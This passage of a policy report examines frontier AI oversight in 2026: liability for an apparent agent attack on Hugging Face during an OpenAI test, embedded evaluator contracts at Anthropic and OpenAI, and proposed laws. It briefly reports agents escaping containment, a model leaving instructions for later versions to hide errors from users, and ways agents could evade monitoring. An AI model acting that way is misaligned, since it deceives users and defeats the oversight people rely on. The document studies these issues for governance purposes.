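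Applying the law raises similar difficulties. Product liability generally applies to things a company has sold or supplied, so it may not cover an internal experiment. A victim could still sue for negligence, arguing that the developer failed to take reasonable care in its tests. Criminal penalties are less certain. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that someone intentionally gained access without permission. Prosecutors would have to connect the agents' actions to a person's intention, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. Huang said only that liabilities "could be" civil or criminal.

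A victim must also want to sue. Nvidia bought Hugging Face for about $13 billion in September, after the attack. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face would probably have sought damages if Nvidia had already owned it in July. Nvidia can afford a long lawsuit, but it is also the labs' main hardware supplier, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. California's lawsuit against OpenAI can go ahead whether or not Hugging Face wants to sue, which is an advantage of letting the state bring a case.

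Klein also objected that legal liability hadn't prevented the risk-taking that led to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks did eventually pay heavily. Bank of America, for example, agreed in 2014 to a $16.65 billion settlement over mortgage securities and related claims. By then many of the people who had made the decisions had collected their bonuses and moved on. A possible penalty for the company years later had given them little reason to turn down a profitable deal.

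The example is less decisive than it sounds, because the law in 2008 had gaps that legislators could have closed, such as the rating agencies' protection from investors' lawsuits. A defender of liability could therefore say that too little liability was partly to blame for the crisis. But that would be a reason to strengthen liability for AI, and Huang says that existing laws are sufficient.

These weaknesses matter more when the possible harm is larger. A developer can pay for damage to a few companies' computers, and the threat of a lawsuit may make it more careful next time. But that threat deters it much less from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than its assets (the judgment-proof problem). In July, Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported that Huang had urged policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that hadn't materialised. He had reason to be wary of speculation,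 but a rule meant to prevent a first catastrophe has to be made before one has happened.

### When a certificate weakens responsibility

People who agree with Huang have a good reason to be cautious about official approval, because a company may treat it as a substitute for its own judgement. Managers who had doubts about a model may find it easier to launch once an auditor has certified it, and after an accident the company and the auditor can each blame the other. The FAA approved the 737 MAX largely on the basis of Boeing's own checks.

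Official approval can even remove a victim's right to compensation. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst inside a patient's artery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before it went on sale, and the US Supreme Court ruled that this approval barred the claims for damages under state law, because a jury could otherwise have imposed requirements different from the federal ones. Patients in that position can generally sue only if the manufacturer broke the federal rules.

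The result came from the wording of a law on medical devices, and legislators could write an AI law differently. They could require an audit and state that passing it is no defence in court, so that a developer would still have a reason to fix problems the auditor missed. Illinois, for instance, could make companies hire auditors without promising those companies any protection from lawsuits. Huang can therefore consistently support auditors and oppose liability relief. This position also addresses the worry about diluted responsibility better than giving immunity to companies that obtain a certificate.

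Companies will find audits less attractive if they pay for them and get no legal immunity in return. An auditor's report could also give a victim's lawyer evidence that the company knew about a fault, and some developers might respond by asking auditors to write less down. So voluntary audits probably need some other reward, such as access to cautious customers, and compulsory ones need rules on what the auditor must report.

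### Who would close a laboratory

Huang's most severe proposal is that a lab that can't contain its experiments should shut down. This goes further than California's SB 53, which gives the state no general power to close a developer. But Huang said "we have to shut the labs down" without specifying who "we" are. If he meant the labs' own managers, his rule depends on them closing their own companies. If he meant the government, it would need legal authority to order the closure and a way to determine that a lab couldn't contain its experiments.

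A developer is unlikely ever to say that it cannot contain its experiments. After an escape, it can say that it has found and fixed the fault, which may well be true. OpenAI strengthened its controls in August but had another escape in September. Its managers could reasonably see this as one more problem to solve, and a critic could as reasonably see it as evidence that the company couldn't contain its agents. Somebody would have to choose between these interpretations, using a standard for how many failures, or how serious a failure, should close a lab.

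American car regulation, which Huang accepts, has parts that could do this. Federal officials set safety standards, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and the government can order a recall of defective vehicles. This leaves most of the engineering to companies, as Huang wants. To apply it to frontier models, though, a legislature would have to pass a new and fairly demanding law that sets standards for containment and gives an agency power over tests inside a company.

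### Huang's testimony to Congress

In December Huang testified to Congress about advanced Nvidia chips that had reached China despite US export controls. He spoke behind closed doors to the leaders of two House committees for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, and publicly to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. The hearings were not about AI safety, but they concerned control of his own company's products, which bears on his argument that the labs should answer for what their systems do.

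Huang acknowledged to the House committees that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied, according to Representative Gregory Meeks in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). He told the senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had broken the law. When a company confidently denies a problem and later admits it, outsiders may have little reason to rely on its confidence, whether it was mistaken or dishonest.

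He also said that Nvidia's supply chain was so complex that it was difficult, if not impossible, to tell exactly where its chips ended up. WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing* reports that he told the committee, "I have come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling," and called for industry and government to work together. The labs say something similar about competition, which is that each can control some of what it does but none can solve the whole problem alone.

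The two cases differ because smugglers deliberately deceive Nvidia about chips that have left its possession, while OpenAI's agents were running in an environment that OpenAI had set up. Huang can therefore consistently hold a lab to a stricter standard for its experiments than he accepts for the resale of his chips. The comparison is much closer when customers misuse a model, and closest for open models, which anyone can copy and change. Smuggling also casts doubt on a promise, reported by Wallstreetcn, that Nvidia would never give its computing power to systems that left humans out of their evaluation. If Nvidia can't tell where its chips are, it can't be sure how the people who have them evaluate their systems.

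Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* reports that Huang's written statement supported open models and said that both open and closed ones needed "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards". The article adds that Hugging Face, which Nvidia now owns, hosts versions of leading Chinese models with their safeguards removed, and that anyone willing to rent enough computing power can download them. Taken literally, a rule against releasing what one can't control would forbid publishing the weights of any dangerous model. Huang presumably means that a developer should be confident a model is safe before releasing it. For an open model, the developer also has to consider anything that others might later do to it.

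The senators didn't think companies could be left to manage sensitive technology alone. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asking whether companies can be trusted with America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". After hearing from Nvidia's general counsel, Representative Brian Mast, also a Republican, said the company's controls had probably been those of a video-game chip maker. Those controls may have suited Nvidia's earlier business, and the frontier labs have outgrown their origins as research organisations even faster.

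The affair also casts doubt on market discipline. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his private life, including a relationship with an executive at a customer under investigation for smuggling. The board reinstated him 11 days later. President Trump, who had lobbied for this, told CNBC that board members were easy to convince once the share price started to fall. Huang denies that Trump pressured them. If Trump's account is right, investors' alarm pushed the board to bring back a valued chief executive while questions about the company's controls were still unresolved.

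### Who gains from each position

Nvidia sells the chips used to train and run the largest models, and it has profited from the race between the labs, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) points out. A law that slowed the race could reduce its sales, and rules on open models could also hurt Hugging Face and Nvidia's own Nemotron models. The kind of safety Huang favours would be much better for Nvidia's business. If his 80/20 split applied to computing power, with 20% going to evaluation, and the labs increased that amount tenfold while leaving the rest unchanged, they would need 2.8 times as much computing power in total. Nvidia would probably supply much of it.

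The labs that ask for regulation have commercial interests too. Huang said in July that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". Axios reported that critics worry the safety campaigns of Anthropic and OpenAI could entrench the two companies' position. Tom's Hardware suspects the labs have used rogue agents partly as marketing. The plaintiffs in an antitrust lawsuit call the labs' agreement to slow development self-serving.

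These motives are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make either side wrong. Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of what it believes than its statements. OpenAI lost at least some revenue by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, while Huang's support for auditors costs Nvidia little as long as they mostly inspect its customers. His objection to liability relief is useful whatever his motives, because legislators can check whether a company's proposals combine new duties with exemptions from old ones. A developer that got both could end up with fewer obligations than it has now.

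## Embedded evaluators: the pledges of September 2026 and the first contracts

On 12 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let outsiders work inside the company and watch it build its models. Amodei called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models still in training. Anthropic committed to this immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. Amodei more broadly wanted to slow the industry down, and he regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to do so.

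Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the same day. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

"Employee-like access" can mean many things, since an engineer and a lawyer at the same company see very different documents. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had set the standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted. The companies and the evaluators had to settle these terms in contracts. In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

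On 29 September both companies also joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI in signing a voluntary accord at the White House. It included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). This promise is weaker because a company could probably keep it without having evaluators work in its offices.

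### Why Apollo wants outsiders there before the launch

Outside evaluators have usually arrived shortly before a launch, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so earlier, during one of OpenAI's own tests. An evaluator waiting for the finished model would have had nothing to examine until after the attack. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo Research is among those who believe outsiders permanently inside OpenAI, following its safety tests, could have prevented the attack.

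Apollo is clearly right about the timing. It is less certain that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack. It ran from a Saturday to a Monday, and OpenAI's staff took another week to connect it with their agents, so outsiders looking at the same records might have been no quicker. They would have had a better chance before the test, by reading the plan and asking what the agents could access and whether they could communicate. But they would have had to pick out that test from everything else the company was doing.

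Some misbehaviour is also easiest to detect in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who saw only the finished model might never have learned of this. But OpenAI published the finding itself, so the example is better evidence for studying training records than for having outsiders do it.

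Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than any outsider could. But it argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that an outside body can gather specialists and share them among several developers. Such a body could also read sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, which would make a developer's claims more believable without revealing the developer's methods. Apollo adds that sharing specialists works only if outside reviews of training become normal, because a single cooperative developer can't support the specialists alone.

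### Anthropic's first evaluators

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. Anthropic said the access would let evaluators watch models during development, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk to employees, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

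METR's six-person team followed in October, on the most generous terms that either company has announced. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR can publish its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on removing only material in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

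By default, Anthropic doesn't share the model's architecture with evaluators, because they may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to do so, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, according to Reuters. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. The top tier adds employee-like access, and so far only METR is in it. A company with several evaluators may therefore have only one that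 fits Amodei's description.

### METR measures how fast Anthropic is moving

On 5 November METR published a separate study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the study had begun well before the embedding pledge and wasn't part of it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full. The study is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn from a frontier developer's private records.

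From mid-August to late October, METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing used in training, measures of the training methods' efficiency, and surveys asking staff how much faster AI made them. It also interviewed about 15 key employees on agreed subjects, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers spent much of their time collecting data for the project and discussing it. METR received most of what it asked for, but Anthropic withheld a few things as too sensitive, according to the passages of the report that Mowshowitz quotes.

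METR measured Anthropic's speed of progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The company therefore made about as much progress in 12 months as it had previously made in 23.

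METR's more cautious overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The wider range presumably allows for doubts that the statistics leave out. One is that the estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", so progress may not have sped up as much on work that needs judgement.

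METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought Anthropic's use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the present speed-up, but that other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the doubling itself. It includes interviews and staff surveys, which were consistent with AI doubling the pace but hard for METR to interpret. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a similar survey.

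METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", ETV Bharat reports. Tests of released models couldn't have settled this. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who looks only at public models can argue that, apart from one jump, progress hasn't sped up at all, but that the data from internal models rule this out.

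The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's policy attaches extra duties to a model that can compress two years of progress into one. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the study and the policy, the company already seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The policy's baseline is the pace of 2018 to 2024 and METR's is more recent, so a doubling on one measure may not be exactly a doubling on the other. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

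#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the public version. In return, METR could describe its access, state that material was missing, and explain whether a finding depended on that material. METR's embedded team has better publication terms, because its agreement limits redactions to set categories.

The material Anthropic removed included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power. METR had seen no convincing evidence that a bottleneck would slow the company within a year, but it wasn't confident, and its view had changed several times as it learned more.

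McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right choice, though it is still considering the matter.

The argument about the roadmap is good, but commercial sensitivity would also justify hiding facts that could be released without harming the public. A reader can't tell which reason explains a missing passage. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report, an idea he credits to Kelsey Piper. This could let lawmakers see the evidence without revealing it to the company's competitors.

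### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had already tried a short form of embedding. From 21 July to 11 August, it let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research study how it monitored its agents. The study began the day after OpenAI realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the researchers' company-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found several ways agents could escape monitoring or security restrictions. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the findings. The public got a broad summary, and the researchers couldn't disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

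In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

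It announced agreements with four of them on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It has also provisionally agreed to assess the company's monitoring again.
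- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

Goodfire's job is closer to making a model safe than to checking a company's claims. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. METR has more freedom, like an inspector, to set its own priorities and follow up on what it finds, but only within the chosen training run and the agreed access.

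#### Apollo's contract

Apollo has published its terms in more detail than the others. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or on later models. They will test four claims:

1. OpenAI's training gave models no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks don't bring it out.
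3. Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model reasoned its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

An outsider with enough access to a finished model could test the second claim. Testing the others requires training records, logs of internal use and details of the company's monitoring. The claim about internal use is especially valuable because a model is less likely to treat ordinary work as a test. If the logs contain no attempts, either there were none or the monitors missed them, so Apollo also needs to establish whether the monitors work.

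OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code and training data, along with records of the models' reasoning and rewards during reinforcement learning. Apollo can also question partly trained versions of the models. Its access is limited to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods. According to UA.News, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

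Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and another on the remaining three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding looks bad. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

The rules on conversations are stricter. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it confirmed the claim independently, perhaps from the system's logs. Otherwise it would need a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the engineer had said.

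There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. A formal statement also commits the company to an answer, and California could fine the company if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The rule works badly when the only evidence is what people remember, because the company then decides whether the public hears that evidence.

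The table compares Apollo's terms with those of three other arrangements.

| Arrangement | People and time | Contact with staff | What the company may remove | Can evaluators disclose the removals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | Two people, three weeks | Some technical staff | Sensitive information | No |
| METR's speed-up study at Anthropic | About 11 weeks | About 15 interviews | Anything | Yes |
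| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Staff encouraged to share information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Yes, and can dispute them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Employees OpenAI has approved | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes, and can explain their effect |

#### The argument over access

Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, thinks the contracts fall short of Altman's promise. He called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). He argued that embedded auditing will work only if auditors have an employee's access instead of being hired for a specific job.

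Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews are important because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

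OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Korbak has a personal quarrel with OpenAI, which is a reason to be careful with his account of its motives. However, Apollo's published terms confirm the main access restrictions he complains about. Ordinary employees don't need permission to speak to a colleague about work. On the terms of this first phase, OpenAI hasn't delivered what Altman promised in September, though it could still do so. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it didn't mention Altman's pledge.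 He also welcomed the agreements, because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them and the assessors are credible.

The restriction on conversations is probably the most serious. An employee must be willing to let OpenAI know about a safety concern before discussing it with Apollo. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared searches of their personal phones. Whether or not those fears are justified, people who have them are unlikely to volunteer bad news through a channel the company controls. Private interviews, which METR has asked developers to allow, would solve much of this problem.

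### What a desk inside the company changes

A visiting evaluator usually answers a question agreed in advance, and the developer can prepare for the visit. An evaluator who stays for months can see what the company does when it is in a hurry, compare its published claims with its internal discussions, notice problems that nobody thought to put in the contract, and check whether repairs worked. METR and Redwood hadn't checked OpenAI's repairs when they reported on their summer pilot, so the public had only OpenAI's word that it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards.

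These advantages depend on broad and lasting access, which Apollo's team will have only in part. It will work inside OpenAI, but under a contract with an end date and a list of questions.

Six people can also read only a small part of what a frontier developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. A team this small can't give the higher levels of assurance about an entire company, and its silence on a subject isn't evidence that it checked.

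None of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or delay a release. An evaluator who discovers that a test environment isn't sealed can warn the staff, argue with managers and perhaps publish a criticism later, but the managers can run the test anyway. A warning from inside may still do more good than a report after the fact, because faults are easier to fix before anything has gone wrong and the people who hear it can act the same day.

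Publication is also restricted, even under Anthropic's terms. Someone at the company decides whether a passage falls into one of the permitted categories for redaction. METR can contest that decision, but it can't publish the missing passage. A dispute would embarrass Anthropic, which gives it some reason to be restrained, though less so for routine deletions that few people would notice.

Anthropic and OpenAI embedded the evaluators voluntarily, and no law obliges them to renew an agreement after a damaging report. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its examiners. Amodei seems to recognise this weakness, since he proposed in November to make embedded evaluators one of five elements of a federal law.

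Each developer knows little about the others' precautions. Having METR inside both companies could help, but the rules that protect trade secrets limit how much. METR's embedded team at Anthropic can't brief its colleagues at OpenAI, and neither team can tell one company what it has seen at the other, so competitors will mostly learn what METR can publish.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

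Accenture has the most obvious financial conflict. Anthropic will pay it directly, and Tom's Guide points out that the two companies had already announced a deal in December 2025 that includes a jointly run business group. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. They wrote that frontier companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, that it should have no other significant business with them, and that its reward should not depend on its findings. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to break the second rule. Anthropic says that in the long run the money should come from a pool or from governments, which is similar to the central fund in the Gujarat experiment.

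Goodfire's position is less clear. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is good evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but a young company with a possible buyer still has a reason to remain on good terms with that buyer.

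METR, which takes no payment from the companies, appears to meet the letter's conditions, although it acknowledges in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have given it access and free use of their models. Its critics are more concerned with personal and intellectual ties. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's connections with Anthropic's investors and staff. Others object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

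Some outside evaluators have close ties to AI companies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

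METR's answer about Christiano deals with the formal conflict, though it can't show that the investigator didn't know the appointment might be coming. There is no evidence that the marriage affected the findings, which were very unflattering to OpenAI. It would still be sensible for evaluators to publish such ties and keep the people concerned off the relevant work.

The charge about effective altruism is different because it concerns what evaluators believe. An evaluator with friends at Anthropic might be too gentle with the company, but if the same person strongly fears AI, they might also be too quick to see danger everywhere. METR has criticised Anthropic's reports twice, which counts against the suspicion of favouritism. But METR's finding that AI is speeding up research also supported Amodei's call to slow down, and it came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to investors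 whom rapid progress might impress. A finding that embarrassed Anthropic without helping its case would be a better test of whether METR favours the company.

Evaluators with different backgrounds could reduce the influence of any one group's assumptions. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a few organisations control oversight. Anthropic expects each lab to work with several evaluators eventually. This would help most if two of them examined the same claim separately and published any disagreements. If each evaluator has a separate subject, as at OpenAI, they don't check each other's work.

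## Proposals for binding rules, June to December 2026

The evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI cannot stop a training run, and American officials have few direct ways to stop one. When the Commerce Department wanted to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public temporarily, it had to rely on an export law, which Representative Ted Lieu called embarrassing, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further tests of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

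Between June and December 2026, companies and legislators proposed more direct methods of making AI safe. The table compares the proposals by who could stop a model and on whose evidence.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Whose evidence would count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June) | A government agency | Qualified outside testers |
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | Perhaps the body itself | The body's own testers |
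| FRONTIER Act (summer) | The federal government, in an emergency | Evaluators embedded in the developer, among others |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Anyone who can show signs of a catastrophic loss of control |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Congress, in advance | Nobody's, during the initial pause |
| White House Accord (29 September) | Only the developer | The developer's outside auditor or evaluator |
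| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | An independent evaluator |
| Amodei's five principles (30 November) | A qualified agency | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators |

### From voluntary checks to a ban

Anthropic had supported state laws that make companies publish their safety practices, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* it said transparency was no longer enough. Under its June framework, a federal agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model. The Decoder reports that the rules would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up that the state laws largely exempt because it has little revenue. But each developer would have to hire its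 own independent evaluator, so the agency would probably rely partly on evidence from an evaluator the developer had chosen.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that American brokers pay for and generally must join. It inspects its members and can fine or expel them, and a government commission supervises it. An AI version could hire specialists quickly, but unless the law made membership compulsory, a developer that disliked a test result could leave.

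In September Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs test each other's models. Rivals have the skill to find faults and no reason to hide them. But they would also gain from delaying a competitor's launch and from examining its model closely.

OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act that month, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. The bill would also give officials strong powers to write detailed rules and an emergency power to shut models down, according to Charlie Bullock of the legal policy group LawAI, whose comments appear in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

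The voluntary White House Accord gives nobody outside the companies that kind of power. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company breaking its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. During the pause, nobody would have to prove that a particular model was dangerous, which is the greatest difficulty in the other proposals. That difficulty would return with the permanent ban, because officials would need tests to decide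 which models surpassed human abilities. Models already beat people at some tasks and fail at others, and a model might hide some of its abilities during testing.

A law also has to specify what happens when the evidence is late. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), criticised a plan for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if the centre missed a deadline. The institute warned that the requirement would have little force unless the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. It added that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster than a private assessment industry built from nothing. In aviation, a delay at the FAA doesn't allow a manufacturer to sell a new aircraft without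 approval. If it did, the manufacturer would have a reason to answer inspectors' questions slowly.

### How California's verifiers will work

California's two laws of September 2026 create a system of private checkers, though most of it won't exist for some time. It has four steps:

1. The state's Government Operations Agency recognises verifiers. Under SB 813, it must take steps by January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Working groups will help it to identify standards.
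2. Auditors register. From January 2029, AB 1405 will prohibit unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains. Registration lets someone do the work, while recognition under SB 813 is a judgement that an organisation is good at it.
3. A developer hires a verifier if it wants one. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which wrote SB 813, calls the framework voluntary. The official summaries of the two laws don't have the state assign anyone, so developers will presumably choose and pay for their own checks, as they do now.
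4. The verifier reports. A registered auditor must give the developer a signed report, and recognised verifiers must report every year to the agency and the legislature. A bad finding doesn't stop a release.

An early version of SB 813 gave the finding much more weight. If a recognised body had certified a model that later injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have given companies good reason to seek a certificate and to seek it from a lenient verifier. The summary of the final law contains no such presumption.

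An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to the summary of the final law, the ban on seeking or accepting such a job applies only during the audit, though auditors are also barred from relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor who hopes to be hired after the audit could still be lenient with the company. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

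Neither law addresses the power developers have over evaluators by controlling their access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him in November on whether to require developers to embed evaluators and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. Requiring embedded evaluators would weaken a developer's threat to refuse access only if the developer couldn't replace an evaluator with a friendlier one.

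### Should verifiers compete for customers?

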